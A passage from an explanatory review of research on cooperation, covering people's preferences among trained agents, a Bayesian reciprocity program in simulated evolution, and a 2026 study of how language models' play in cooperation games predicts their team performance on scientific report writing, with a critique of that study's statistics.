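The researchers trained agents that differed in how much weight they gave to the other player's reward and how competently they played. About 500 people took part. People's impressions of an agent's warmth and competence predicted whether they preferred it, even after allowing for the score. In a further experiment, people chose between playing another game with the same agent and playing alone, and their impressions again predicted the choice better than the score did.

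Whether people choose to leave an agent is useful evidence in a mixed-motive game because leaving gives them some protection against an agent that earns well at their expense. But the study varied the agents' objectives and skill, not how well they modelled their partners. Someone may like an agent that leaves their coins alone even if it can't predict what they will do next.

### Reciprocity with a model of the partner

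*Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) presents the Bayesian Reciprocator, a program whose objective depends on its model of other players. No people played in this study. The program values another player's payoff only to the extent that it believes the other player does the same. It infers this from the player's behaviour by updating probabilities about their preferences, beliefs and strategy.

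The Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section shows why this could work. Cooperating instead of defecting lowers the agent's payoff by 0.5 and raises its partner's by 1.5, whatever the partner does. An agent that gives the partner's payoff a weight of w should therefore cooperate when 1.5w is greater than 0.5, which means w is above 1/3. In a simplified version, w is the agent's estimate of the probability that the partner is also a reciprocator. The agent then cooperates with a stranger it considers 50% likely to be one, and stops if the stranger's behaviour lowers that estimate below 1/3.

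In simulated evolution, where more successful strategies become more common, the Bayesian Reciprocator outcompeted fixed rules such as tit-for-tat and sustained cooperation in a wider range of conditions. It also worked when every game was new, with no last move to copy, and when players met only once but could watch how others behaved. This is good evidence that partner modelling can support cooperation when the agent's objective uses it. People's reasons for cooperating might be harder to infer, since they need not fit the program's assumptions.

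### Language models in cooperation games

In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) asked whether a language model's behaviour in cooperation games predicts how well it works in a team. They tested 41 openly available models, without human players, in six games that each had ten players in two groups.

In one game, every player chooses an effort from 0 to 10 and scores twice the lowest effort anyone chose, minus their own effort. If all choose 10, each scores 10. If one player drops to 0, that player scores 0 and the others each score -10. Nobody gains by cutting their effort first, so the main difficulty is trusting the others to keep theirs up.

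In another game, ten players can each take up to 10 tokens from a pool of 100. Whatever is left is tripled and shared equally. A player who takes a token gains 1 but loses 0.3 from their share, so each does better by taking more. If everyone takes 10, they get 10 each, but if nobody takes any, they get 30 each.

The models came close to the best joint outcome in 64% of the effort games but only 0.5% of the shared-pool games. What the players stood to gain by not cooperating affected play far more than instructions to reason about the other players' minds. On a scale where 0 is the best joint outcome and 1 is the result expected from self-interested players, the instructions moved play 0.035 closer to the best outcome on average, while the two games differed by about 0.47 after allowing for other factors.

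In the team task, four groups of agents shared a budget while analysing data and writing a scientific report. Telling the agents to consider other agents' minds made the reports slightly more complete but had no clear effect on accuracy or quality. Kumar and colleagues suggest that models may be able to describe what others know without using that knowledge in a complicated task, as Juneja and colleagues had found with agents in a simulated house.

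Behaviour in the games predicted the results. Models that chose higher effort wrote reports that were more accurate but less complete and of lower quality. The most consistent predictor was how much a model drew from a common pool, in a game where players can use it to improve their own group's work. Models that drew more did worse on all three measures.

These predictions are probably less certain than their reported margins of error. The study has 3,473 combinations of model and task conditions but only 41 models, and a model's game behaviour is the same in every combination. The formula for predicting team results has no term for other lasting differences between models, so it treats repeated results from one model as more independent than they are. Two versions of the shared-pool game also have large, opposite effects on quality, which often happens when two predictors measure nearly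 the same thing.

The games and the team task also measure different outcomes. The games compare each model's choices with those that would be best for the group, while the team task judges everyone on a single report. A model that scores well on both may work well with other programs, but the study didn't test what a person with their own interests would gain or lose by working with it.
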